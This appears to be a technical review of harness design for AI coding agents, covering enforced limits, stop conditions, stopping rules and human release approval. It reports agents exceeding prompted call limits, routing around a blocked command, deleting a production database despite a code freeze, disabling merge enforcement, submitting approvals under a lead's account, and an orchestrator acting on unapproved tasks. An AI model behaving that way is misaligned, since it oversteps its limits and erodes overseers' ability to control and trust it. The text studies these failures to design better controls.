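Their main result is that the loop with enforced limits translated about as many files as the multi-agent workflow at roughly one third of the cost per file. This fits the Opus 5 runs, where the enforced loop averaged about $1.02 per file and the multi-agent workflow $2.91. But the two setups differ in both the harness and how they divide the work. The fairest test of the division of work compares two Claude Code runs that used Opus 5 to translate the same 15 files, in which the loop cost about 40% as much as the multi-agent workflow.

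Dhruv and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated reading. Each file was small compared with the background material an agent needed to understand it, and every parallel agent had to read that material for itself. Parallel agents might do better on tasks that share less background.

The clearest evidence for enforcement is how well the agents kept to their limits. An author agent could make at most 30 model calls in one pass. Author agents often exceeded this limit in the prompted loop, where one made 67 calls, but none exceeded it in the enforced loop.

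CodeScribe enforces its limits by checking each tool call before running it. It counts the calls, blocks commands that are not on an approved list and rejects calls that keep failing. After several failures in a row, it instructs the agent to report that it is stuck. Each rejection includes an error message, so the agent can adapt. When CodeScribe blocked one text-processing command, the agent did the same job with a line of Python. This let the agent continue working, but it also shows that an agent may still find another way to do what a blocked command does.

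Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a much more damaging case, in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze in July 2025. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but nothing in the system enforced it.

The costs are weaker evidence for enforcement. CodeScribe also manages the agent's context and reuses previously processed text, both of which save money. One prompted Opus 5 run cost $1.18 per file with the help of notes that Claude Code had saved during an earlier run, and the next run, without the notes, cost $1.88. With Sonnet 5, the enforced loop cost more than the prompted one. Dhruv and colleagues think that some of its many extra tool calls came from rejected commands.

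There are other reasons for caution. The study covers one task, with one to three runs of each combination of setup and model. The researchers also built CodeScribe. They had Claude write the scripts for both Claude Code setups but supervised its work on the multi-agent one much less closely, so a better design might narrow the gap.

The file counts also include translations that no person had yet accepted, so these are not costs per accepted change. In one file that defined number types, some runs wrote plain integers and others defined real C++ types. Both versions passed every benchmark because none of the translated code used those definitions. Dhruv and colleagues counted the file only when a run had defined real types.

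### Ceilings on time, tokens and money

An attempt can take seconds or hours, so a limit on attempts doesn't determine how long a run takes or how much it costs. A harness may also need limits on time, tokens and money.

A time ceiling has to apply during an attempt as well as between attempts. All 69 loops in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue had a declared time ceiling, but the harness checked it only before each attempt. One loop with a 120-second ceiling ran for more than 300 seconds in a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

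Fixing this exposed a second mistake: most of the time limits were too short for the number of attempts allowed. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker in their tests took less than half a second per attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

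They now set the ceiling at 90 seconds per attempt, plus a reserve for a written handover. Three quarters of the turns took 72.5 seconds or less, and they rounded that figure up to 90. They didn't base the ceiling on the slowest turn, which took 270.6 seconds, because a run would then reach its attempt limit before it reached the ceiling.

The handover is a note on what the worker did before time ran out. Without it, the next run starts with no record of what the worker learned in the last one, and a task that needs more than one run may never finish. The time reserved for writing the note must come out of the declared ceiling. If the worker got extra time after the ceiling, nobody could know the maximum length of a run in advance.

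For five attempts, the password loop would have 450 seconds to work and a 60-second reserve, so the declared ceiling is 510 seconds. The harness stops the agent's work at 450 seconds and gives it up to a minute to list the changes it made, the findings still open and the repairs it tried. If a person stops the run with the kill switch, the agent gets no time to write this list, because the person wants it to stop immediately.

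The ceiling doesn't cut off the judge, because an interrupted check gives no verdict. The judge has its own time limit, which adds to the run's maximum length. With a 120-second judge limit, the password run could last up to 630 seconds. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, the judge's limit equals the declared ceiling, so a run can take twice as long as declared.

A token ceiling limits how much text the models process and produce over the whole run. If the harness receives the token count only after each model call, the last call can push the total over the ceiling, so stopping slightly early is sensible.

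Token counts are a poor measure of spending because token prices differ so much. At the list prices Dhruv and colleagues used, a million tokens of Opus 5 output cost $25, while rereading a million tokens of stored context cost $0.50. In one author pass they published, about 2.04 million of the 2.36 million tokens were stored context. Per-token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of finished work. Sonnet 5 cost less than half as much per token as Opus 5, but in the enforced loop it cost about twice as much per translated file.

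Enforcing a spending cap requires a count of each type of token and the current prices. Some model providers don't report usage. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness records such a provider as unmetered and, if a spending cap is set, blocks the run instead of treating the calls as free.

An attempt limit can still help with a budget, but it sets a maximum cost only if each attempt's cost is also capped. For example, if the harness stops any attempt in the password team's three linked loops once it has cost $2, the limit of 30 attempts keeps the run's total cost to about $60.

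## Stop conditions and how a loop reports its end

A limit can stop a run while the work still has defects, so how a harness reports each ending affects what people do with the result.

### Five terminal states

In the scheme of Bhardwaj and colleagues, every run ends in exactly one of five states.

| State | What ended the run | Example from the password loop | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
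| Done | the judge passed the work | the fourth attempt scores 4 and passes all tests | decide whether to merge |
| Halted | the run reached a limit or stopped making progress | the fifth attempt still scores 3 | read the open findings, then change the task or drop it |
| Paused | the run needs a person's approval to continue | the next step would email real customers | approve or refuse |
| Killed | a person used the kill switch | the agent has started editing the payment code | find out why before starting another run |
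| Error | the judge could not reach a verdict | the file of test data is unreadable | repair the judge and start again |

A paused run can resume, so its ending is only provisional.

The halted and error outcomes are easy to confuse because both leave the team without accepted work. After a halt, the team knows that the worker tried and did not succeed, whereas after an error it knows nothing about the work.

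Suppose the fifth attempt at the password change scores 3 because the link still works in two windows, and the harness reports only "finished". A person who has merged a dozen finished runs that week may merge this one too. If another loop starts writing the email as soon as the code is finished, it uses more attempts to build on code that never met its target.

A broken judge can cause the same damage. Suppose the harness pipes the test output to a second program that saves it in a log. By default, a Unix shell reports the exit code of the last program in a pipeline. If the test runner crashes on startup, the logging program still finishes normally and returns zero, which the harness treats as a pass. The run can then end as done although no test ran. If the harness instead reports the crash as a halt, the team may decide that the task is too hard and raise the attempt limit, which only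 leads to more crashes.

The order of the checks also matters. In the procedure Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the harness checks first for a pass, then for a judge that could not reach a verdict, then for a lack of progress, and last for the attempt limit. If it checked the limit first, it would report a fifth attempt that met the target as halted, and the team might throw away sound work.

Their scheme reserves "killed" for the kill switch, but the procedure also returns it when the worker has changed a protected file, such as a test. The harness should therefore store a reason next to the state, because a worker that changed a test may do it again on the next run, even though no such explanation is needed by a person who pressed the switch.

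Macedo uses a different list: success, no-op, blocked, stalled and exhausted. A stalled run stopped improving, while an exhausted run ran out of budget. The distinction is useful because a few more attempts might help a run whose score was still rising, but probably not one that had been stuck for three rounds. A no-op run found nothing to do, which is common when a schedule starts the loop.

A run made up of several loops needs its own definition of done. Bhardwaj and colleagues count a run as done only if every loop in it ended as done. They left this definition out of a draft, so their proof about finished runs had no precise meaning until an outside audit revealed the omission.

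Their harness also keeps a record of each attempt, with the verdict, the decision, the budget used and a hash of the previous record (a short code computed from its contents). Editing one record breaks the chain, so an auditor who has only the run's folder can confirm that each "done" has a passing verdict. The hashes aren't signed, so someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute them all. The harness also writes a record when it stops at the limit, so a run that reaches a limit of ten attempts has eleven records. Unless the harness marks the last one as a stop, a summary will show that the run used 110% of its attempts.

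One of their tests, which any team can copy, pairs a worker that always claims to be finished with a judge that always rejects the work. The run must end as halted. If it ends as done, the worker's claim is affecting the outcome.

### The no-progress rule

An attempt limit gives a stuck run as many attempts as an improving one. A no-progress rule ends the stuck run sooner. The team chooses a measure of progress and a number w, and the harness stops the run after w consecutive attempts that leave the measure unchanged.

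Let m be the attempt limit and j the last attempt that changed the measure. The run then makes at most

min(m, w + j)

attempts. Nothing changes after attempt j, so the window fills at attempt j + w unless the run reaches its limit first. If no attempt changes the measure, j is 0 and the run ends after w attempts.

The password loop has m = 5 and w = 2. If its score last improves on the second attempt, the run ends after the fourth. If the score last improves on the fourth attempt without reaching the target, w + j is 6, so the limit of five attempts ends the run.

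Nobody knows j before a run starts, so the only guaranteed maximum is still m. The rule saves money on stuck runs, but the team has to budget for all five attempts.

The result also depends on who defines progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure it by the judge's evidence and ignore the worker's account of its own effort. This is sound, since an agent can describe almost any round of edits as progress. But their bound counts every change, even one for the worse, so a score that alternates between two values keeps resetting the window. The password loop avoids this by comparing each score with the best so far.

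A coarse measure can miss progress and end a good run. With a window of one, the password run would have stopped after its third attempt, because a partial repair left the score at 3, even though the next attempt met the target. Counting the passing tests for double use might have shown the improvement. Noise can make a measure show progress where there is none. If a model judge gives an attempt an extra point by chance, better attempts may then fail to beat that score.

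### How shipped tools decide that the work is done

Commercial and open-source tools differ mainly in who makes this decision. These products change quickly. The table describes Claude Code as of November 2026, Codex and GoalLoop as of June, and the other two as Bhardwaj and colleagues found them in August.

| Tool | What decides that the work is done | Limits on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's goal command | a separate small model that reads the conversation | an optional clause in the goal, which the same model judges |
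| Codex's goal command | the working model, after it reviews its evidence | a budget outside the model's control |
| Strands GoalLoop | a function or a model judge | attempts and time, both unlimited by default |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework Harness | evaluators or rules that run alongside the agent | an optional cap on repeats and a cap on iterations per request |
| DeepSeek's harness | the worker's own declaration | a cap on rounds |

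Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a small model that checks the user's condition after every turn. It returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason that guides the agent's next turn. The small model can't open files or run commands. "Impossible" is a judgement about the task, unlike the incapacity verdict, which means the judge is broken.

The user can cap the run by adding a clause to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the clause, and the small model decides whether the agent has reached the limit. The cap is therefore a prompted limit, and author agents often exceeded such limits in the MCFM translation study.

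The clause also makes it unclear how the run ended. Anthropic lists no separate verdict for running out of turns. Because reaching the limit is one of two ways to satisfy the condition, the small model may well return "met", and Claude Code records a met goal as achieved. A user who adds such a clause should check whether the run met the real condition or only reached the limit. A Stop hook, a setting that runs the team's own script after each turn, is safer because the script can run the tests itself.

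Claude Code handles errors more clearly. If the account runs out of credit or the model is unavailable, it clears the goal and prints a warning with the cause. If a server is overloaded, Claude Code retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. A paused run in Bhardwaj and colleagues' scheme is always waiting for a person, but a paused goal in Claude Code may be waiting for a service to recover.

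Codex labels its end states more clearly but has a weaker judge. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes four states: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. Reaching the budget does not count as completing the goal, and the agent is supposed to stop, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. But the model doing the work also marks the goal complete. Its instructions require it to compare the goal with concrete evidence first, such as test results and logs. That should prevent some careless claims, although the same model still interprets the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition".

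Both goal commands have a rule to catch an agent that talks without acting. Claude Code stops after several consecutive turns without a tool call, and Codex suppresses the next automatic turn after a single turn without one. Neither rule would stop an agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test, because both check for activity rather than improvement.

GoalLoop is an add-on for Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* explains that the developer can supply a function that runs a test suite or describe the goal in plain language for a model judge. By default, the judge uses the same model as the worker. The result contains a pass or fail, the reason for stopping and a list of the attempts, so the calling program can distinguish a run that reached a limit from one that succeeded. A developer who sets no limits gets a warning but can still run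 the loop. The loop checks the time limit only between attempts, a gap that Bhardwaj and colleagues also found in their own harness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues base their description of the other two tools on the tools' documentation. Microsoft's harness can rerun the agent until an evaluator or a rule is satisfied. The evaluator runs in the same software environment as the agent, with no guarantee that the agent can't alter it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented limit on tokens or time, and Microsoft still labelled the looping feature experimental.

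DeepSeek's harness gives one fixed objective to a series of fresh workers until a worker declares it complete or the rounds run out. The harness accepts a declaration only if it comes with confirmed input from a person or from the current round of the current goal. This stops an outdated worker from closing a newer goal, but a current worker can still wrongly declare the goal complete. Every request to the model includes a reminder that completion is only the worker's report.

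Of these tools, GoalLoop comes closest to a bounded loop, but only if the developer supplies a test function, sets an attempt limit and keeps the agent from editing the tests.

### Work after the tests pass

Within a single attempt, the agent usually decides for itself when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after their own tests pass and whether that extra work improves the result.

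They collected about 6,000 runs by eight open models on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. They recovered the patch at each step by replaying the recorded commands or saving snapshots during the run. They then scored intermediate patches with hidden tests, whose results the agents never saw, and calculated how much the run had cost by each step.

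This method reduces the number of tasks needed to compare stopping rules. A rule that only ends a run doesn't change anything before that point, so one recording shows both what the agent would have submitted under the rule and what it actually submitted. On one set of tasks, detecting a two-point change in the share of problems solved would take 56 tasks this way and about 1,200 with separate runs, more than twice as many as the benchmark contains. The comparison depends on accurate recordings. The reconstructed final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was right.

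In mini-SWE-agent, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a point where its tests passed in 60% of runs. It then issued 18 more commands on average, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80% to 87% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had when the tests passed. In SWE-agent, the work after the first pass accounted for 66% of the cost.

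Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops the agent once its tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, the rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of problems solved by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but only if the whole 95% confidence interval stayed within that margin. The interval extended past it, so the experiment did not establish that the rule preserves quality.

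An earlier version of the analysis passed this test, with an estimated loss of zero. The scoring ignored edits the agent had staged (marked for the next commit), so some finished patches looked empty. Correcting this raised the score of the full runs and revealed the loss. A team that measures its own stopping rule should first check that it is scoring the patch the agent actually produced.

Stopping at the first pass saved slightly more, between 24% and 31%, but lost up to 3.9 points. Waiting for a second pass probably helps because an agent that reruns tests without editing has mostly finished making changes. The second result itself adds no information about the patch if the test is repeatable and the patch is unchanged. Rerunning tests without editing is much weaker evidence that the code works. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which a detected test pass triggered a stop.

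#### Asking a model when to stop

Yang and colleagues also tried letting a model decide when to stop. In 439 cases, they asked the agent at its first passing test whether it would submit now. It answered yes only 6% to 7% of the time, and stopping when it did changed the cost by less than 1%. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests. Instructing the agent to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed did a little better, saving 8.4%.

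A fresh copy of the same model, given only the problem, the patch and the passing test, then made the decision. It had the agent continue on 160 of the 272 patches that were already correct. It saved 14.0%, while the twice-passed rule saved 20.8% on the same runs with the same change in quality. This fits the strictness Jin and Chen found in model reviewers and shows that a separate judge can be a poor stopping rule even when it rarely accepts bad work.

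Training the model to stop worked better than asking it to. Yang and colleagues trained it on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, and it learned to stop by itself. Across six training runs, this saved 30% on average with a loss of 1.2 points, but again they could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. When they cut the training examples at random places instead, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of the problems.

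#### Why the same rule costs more in one harness

With the same model, the twice-passed rule lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent but only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into three factors.

Let Q be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. For each run, the effect of the rule is Q at the stopping point minus Q at the end. The effect is zero if the rule never fires. It is also zero if the rule fires but the agent would have submitted the same patch anyway. Only runs in which the rule fires and the patch later changes can affect the average, so

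ΔQ = −r × u × δ

where

- r is the share of runs in which the rule fires
- u is the share of those runs in which the patch later changes
- δ is the net repair per change, meaning the average of Q at the end minus Q at the stopping point in those changed runs

The minus sign is there because stopping gives up whatever the later changes would have repaired.

| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
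| Rule fires (r) | roughly 40% | 88% |
| Patch later changes (u) | 10% | 40% |
| Net repair per change (δ) | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Loss from stopping | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |

For SWE-agent, 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 is 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 40% firing rate for mini-SWE-agent is approximate because it is inferred from the other rounded figures.

A later change was worth about the same in both harnesses, but SWE-agent made such changes four times as often. It also ran nearly twice as many steps and tested its work more often. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each harness made these changes. It also seems to matter that the rule stopped about twice as large a share of runs in SWE-agent.

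The net repair can also be negative, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping after two passes raised its share of problems solved by 0.9 points. For some other models the rule had almost no effect. Qwen3-Coder ran a recognisable test command only 34 times in 230 runs and mostly checked its work with its own scripts, so the rule never triggered. Counting a successful script as a pass is risky. When Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-27B, the two versions of the rule lowered its score by 8.7 and 5.7 points.

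A team can measure r and u from the logs of ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires trusted tests that the agent hasn't seen. Borrowing δ from other models is unsafe because its sign can differ between models, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage in using a borrowed δ to predict the loss for a new model.

All eight models are open, and extended reasoning was switched off where possible, so stronger commercial agents may behave differently. The savings cover only token costs, not the cost of running the tests. In the password loop, the harness could use the twice-passed rule to end an attempt and hand the code to the reviewer. An early stop should do less harm there because the reviewer can send the code back, though each return would use one of the five attempts.

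#### Giving up

Yang and colleagues also calculated how much an ideal rule could save if it knew the hidden test results. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75% of the cost without solving fewer problems. Of that saving, 36 percentage points would come from immediately abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed, and the rest from stopping the other runs as soon as the patch was correct. No real harness has this information, but the result suggests that recognising hopeless runs better could save almost as much as recognising finished ones better.

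A simple cap on turns is a poor way to do this. Yang and colleagues tested a published rule that ends any run longer than three quarters of the agent's usual runs. It saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lost 8 to 16 points, because it discarded whatever the agent had written by then. When the harness instead submitted the current patch at the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points. These figures are approximate because they use the older scoring. A bounded loop can easily do something similar. When an attempt runs out of time, the harness should send the unfinished version to the judge before it reports a halt.

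## The human decision to release

When the password loop ends as done, a person still has to decide whether to merge the pull request. That decision is the last chance before release to catch a defect that both judges missed, and it settles who is responsible for the change afterward. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software architecture documents, a person takes responsibility for a document by signing it. Until a human expert has reviewed it, the document must carry the name of the agent that generated it.

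### Four things a person can approve

Developers tend to use "human in the loop" for several kinds of human involvement in agent work. These kinds differ in what the person decides and what happens if the person refuses.

| Role | Question for the person | Example from the password loop | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | May the agent take this step? | sending a test email to real customers | the agent can't take the step |
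| Watching a run | Should the run continue? | the agent has started editing the payment code | the kill switch ends the run |
| Judging an attempt | Does the work meet the target? | checking that the link expires on time | the agent gets feedback and tries again |
| Releasing the result | Should anyone use this work? | merging the finished change | the change stays out of the main code |

Someone who approved every command during a run has not approved the result, because a series of harmless steps can still produce bad code.

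A human judge applies the target that the team set before the run, while the person who decides on release can refuse work that meets that target, for instance because the company is about to replace its whole login system. If the refusal reveals a missing requirement, that requirement belongs in the target of a new run, because sending it back into the same run would make the person another judge.

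### Why proofs leave the person out

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that linked loops must end, but their proof assumes that no loop is paused for an approval, because nobody can prove how long a person will take to respond. They describe termination as a statement about the machine's work, "with the human left explicitly outside it".

*FAOPs* (2026), a formal scheme for agent workflows, accounts for the wait for a person by setting a deadline on every question put to one. If no answer arrives in time, the workflow must either handle the silence within a fixed budget or report failure. The workflow is then guaranteed to end again, but the team still has to choose how it treats silence. A workflow that treats silence as consent would finish on time without a person having made the decision.

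The release decision doesn't need a deadline to make the loop stop, because the loop has already ended. The pull request can wait for weeks without using any tokens. But the main code keeps changing in the meantime, so the test results slowly lose their value.

### What makes an approval valid

An approval should meet four conditions before anyone relies on it:

- A named person other than the author gave it.
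- It identifies the exact version of the work.
- The evidence is current, meaning that the required checks ran on that version and finished before the release.
- The person had the authority to refuse, and a refusal would have stopped the release.

When an agent writes the code, the person who wrote its instructions is the closest thing to a human author and shouldn't be the only one to approve the result. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a financial software startup, notes that GitHub has a similar rule for its own coding agent, under which approval by the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required reviews. A developer who works alone has no second person to approve the code, but should at least not describe it as independently reviewed.

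A person's authority to refuse a merge depends on who can carry it out. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that, before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the credential needed to perform it. Now an agent may hold the credential while the person reads the diff somewhere else, so the agent can merge even if the person refuses.

Their remedy is to give the credential only to a small separate program. When someone approves a change, the system records a hash of the code, the evidence the person saw and the version of the approval policy. Before merging, the program compares this record with the pending change and with the steps the workflow took, and blocks the merge if anything doesn't match. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" would fail, because it doesn't identify what she approved.

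Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on artificial workflow plans with deliberate faults, such as a missing approval step, and on 271,035 records from public code review, translation and writing datasets. The design looks feasible, but they did not compare it with an approval system in live use, so its effect on bad releases is unknown.

### A commit added after approval

Suppose a reviewer approves the password change after the fourth attempt, and the agent then adds a commit to rename the unclear variable. The approval covers only the older version. The new commit may only rename the variable, but the reviewer can't know that without looking at it.

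GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when the code changes, but only on branches (separate lines of work in a repository) where the team has turned this protection on. Manji, who leads a three-person engineering team at the startup Bashi AI, reports that GitHub cancelled 106 approvals there in under three weeks, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought in the latest main code. In another 51, a person or agent had rewritten the branch's history, and in the remaining 26, new commits had been added on top of the approved one. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they were merged.

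One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". This means the rule adds little work, but it also makes it easy to approve a diff without thinking.

The protection covered only the main and production branches. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests, each into the one below it, in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all seven, but most of the merges changed the next pull request, so six of the approvals were for outdated versions. The tests on those six pull requests started only after the merges, although all later passed.

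The combined change still had to enter the main code through an eighth pull request. GitHub cancelled the old approval on that pull request, and the engineer approved the final version. The gate worked as the team intended, but that one approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. The record can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its separate parts.

A conditional approval causes a similar problem. In the same study, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the pull requests without the fix. A reviewer who wants a change made before the merge should request it and withhold approval.

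### An approval entered by an agent

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites Manji's study of a fintech startup, in which 71 of 263 merges had only one approval, submitted by an agent through the technical lead's account. The figure is accurate, but it does not mean that 71 changes were merged without a human decision.

The 263 merges are all those into the main code between 3 and 16 October, except a bot's routine updates. Each had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's, both on the exact version merged, so by the usual standard the control worked every time. An engineer's account gave the approval for 192 merges. For the other 71, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and his saved session logs show that an agent submitted each of those approvals.

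An agent usually reviewed an engineer's pull request, checked that the tests had passed on the current version and entered the approval under Manji's name. Sometimes Manji had made the decision, and sometimes he had left it to the agent. He kept no record of which, and GitHub's record looks the same either way, so nobody can now establish who decided on each of those 71 merges. In 57 of them, the engineer's code also showed signs of an agent's work, so agents had taken part in both writing and reviewing the code while the record showed two people.

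The other 192 merges may not have been reviewed purely by humans either. Manji had no session logs from the engineers' computers, and one engineer said that agents drafted the reviews while a person checked the findings and decided what to post.

An approval that an agent enters may still reflect a sound human decision, but the team can't prove it. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. This has mattered more since September 2026, when GitHub started letting its own AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number.

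Agents also need to be unable to change the approval rules. Earlier in the study, agents at Bashi AI turned enforcement off for individual merges and restored it afterwards, often under a declared emergency procedure. The team had not tested most of the remedies when Manji wrote the paper. The study covers one very small team, with two weeks of continuous enforcement, and its author also ran the agents.

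### Approval at every stage

Abdo and Brom's own study examines a workflow that requires human approval much more often. The work moves from a record of decisions to a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and then to execution and archiving. The user must approve each stage before the next begins. During execution, an agent called the orchestrator gives tasks to other agents. After each block of tasks, it checks for changes to files that no task had declared, and it should stop if it finds any. Almost all of these controls are instructions to the model they are meant to constrain.

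Abdo and Brom audited the records of nine features in seven of their own projects, which ranged from scientific software to books and the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them in only four. Six of the 11 came from file-syncing software and three from changes the users had requested or authorised during the work. Only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, so the count of 11 is probably too low.

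In one project, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to a list the users had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes. The users later objected and had the replacement reversed. An approval should therefore name the work it covers, and the harness should check for it instead of letting the agent interpret a conversation.

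The users also weakened the gates. After a check stopped one project, they told the agent to continue without asking at each step.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the records. They had no comparison case without the gates, so the audit documents ways approval failed but can't show how much bad work the gates prevented.

### How closely people look

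Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the role the policies gave them. The book says that default acceptance and time pressure can turn approval into acquiescence, and reports that its author's own approval queue failed an audit for such problems. It also acknowledges that its evidence on human gates is not strong, and government oversight is quite different from code review.

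*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on review load. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
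| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level, averaged across the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from using AI is 1.46 times.

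The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers read every change as closely as before when they had twice as many and the changes were larger, though some silent approvals may have come from careful readers who had nothing to add.

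After adjusting for author, month and size, He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review. These pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to being merged or closed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code in open-source projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active accounts may explain it. For the group the study calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before the researchers could detect any AI use, and it later fell below 30%.

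*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though low ownership would normally be a reason to look more closely.

### What flat revert rates show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as the volume grew. In the week after an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Authors were therefore busier in general, without a clear shift toward repairs.

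These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If reviewers had started approving a lot of code that broke immediately, someone would have had to remove it.

Stable revert rates don't show that quality stayed the same. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. If a change left the password link working in two windows, nobody would revert it until someone discovered the flaw. He and colleagues acknowledge that counts of reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is difficult to maintain. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable or falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share fell even though developers had more changes to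 undo.

The flat rate also cannot show that human review was unnecessary, because automated review expanded in the same months and may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. A merge is also weaker evidence of quality if the people and programs that approve merges have become more lenient.

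### What helps a person decide

Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a test that had passed on the server and saw it fail in three of five runs on their own computer. The other tried boundary values, and thought reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little.

A reviewer with time for only one or two such tests needs to know where to aim them. For the password change, the harness could present:

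- the exact version and the size of the change
- the unresolved finding about the variable name
- the run's record, including that the third attempt left the link usable in two windows
- the checks that did not run, such as delivery of a real email
- the agent's own report of any special cases in the code

The run's record helps a reviewer decide what to test because it shows where the agent had difficulty. If the agent needed two attempts to stop a single-use link from working twice, the reviewer can check the fix by opening the link in two windows.

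Checks that did not run need their own line because people can mistake a missing result for a pass. At Bashi AI, a script once recorded four merges as having passed the tests when three had failed and the fourth had no test run before the merge. *A-SAW* likewise requires agents to mark what they could not establish instead of covering the gap with plausible prose.

Smaller changes are easier to test and understand. In He and colleagues' study, the median pull request nearly doubled in size while human comments became rarer, so a team may need to limit the size of pull requests. Splitting a large change helps only if the person deciding on release also checks the parts together.

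*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a useful format for asking a person questions, in which each question comes with labelled choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The recommendation saves time but may encourage automation bias, so it is probably better to show the facts and unresolved findings first.

### Whether people should still read the code

Practitioners disagree about how much code people should read. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a post titled "AI Didn't Kill Code Review – You Did" and others that complain about longer review queues.

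Some want people to examine the evidence and the exceptions instead of reading diffs. Manji cites a 2026 paper by Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review, and a report from Anthropic that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line. Proponents argue that agents write code faster than people can read it, that hurried reading catches little, and that people can do more good by deciding whether a change should exist and testing its riskiest claims. An engineer at Bashi AI said the effort had moved "away from reading code and more towards decisions".

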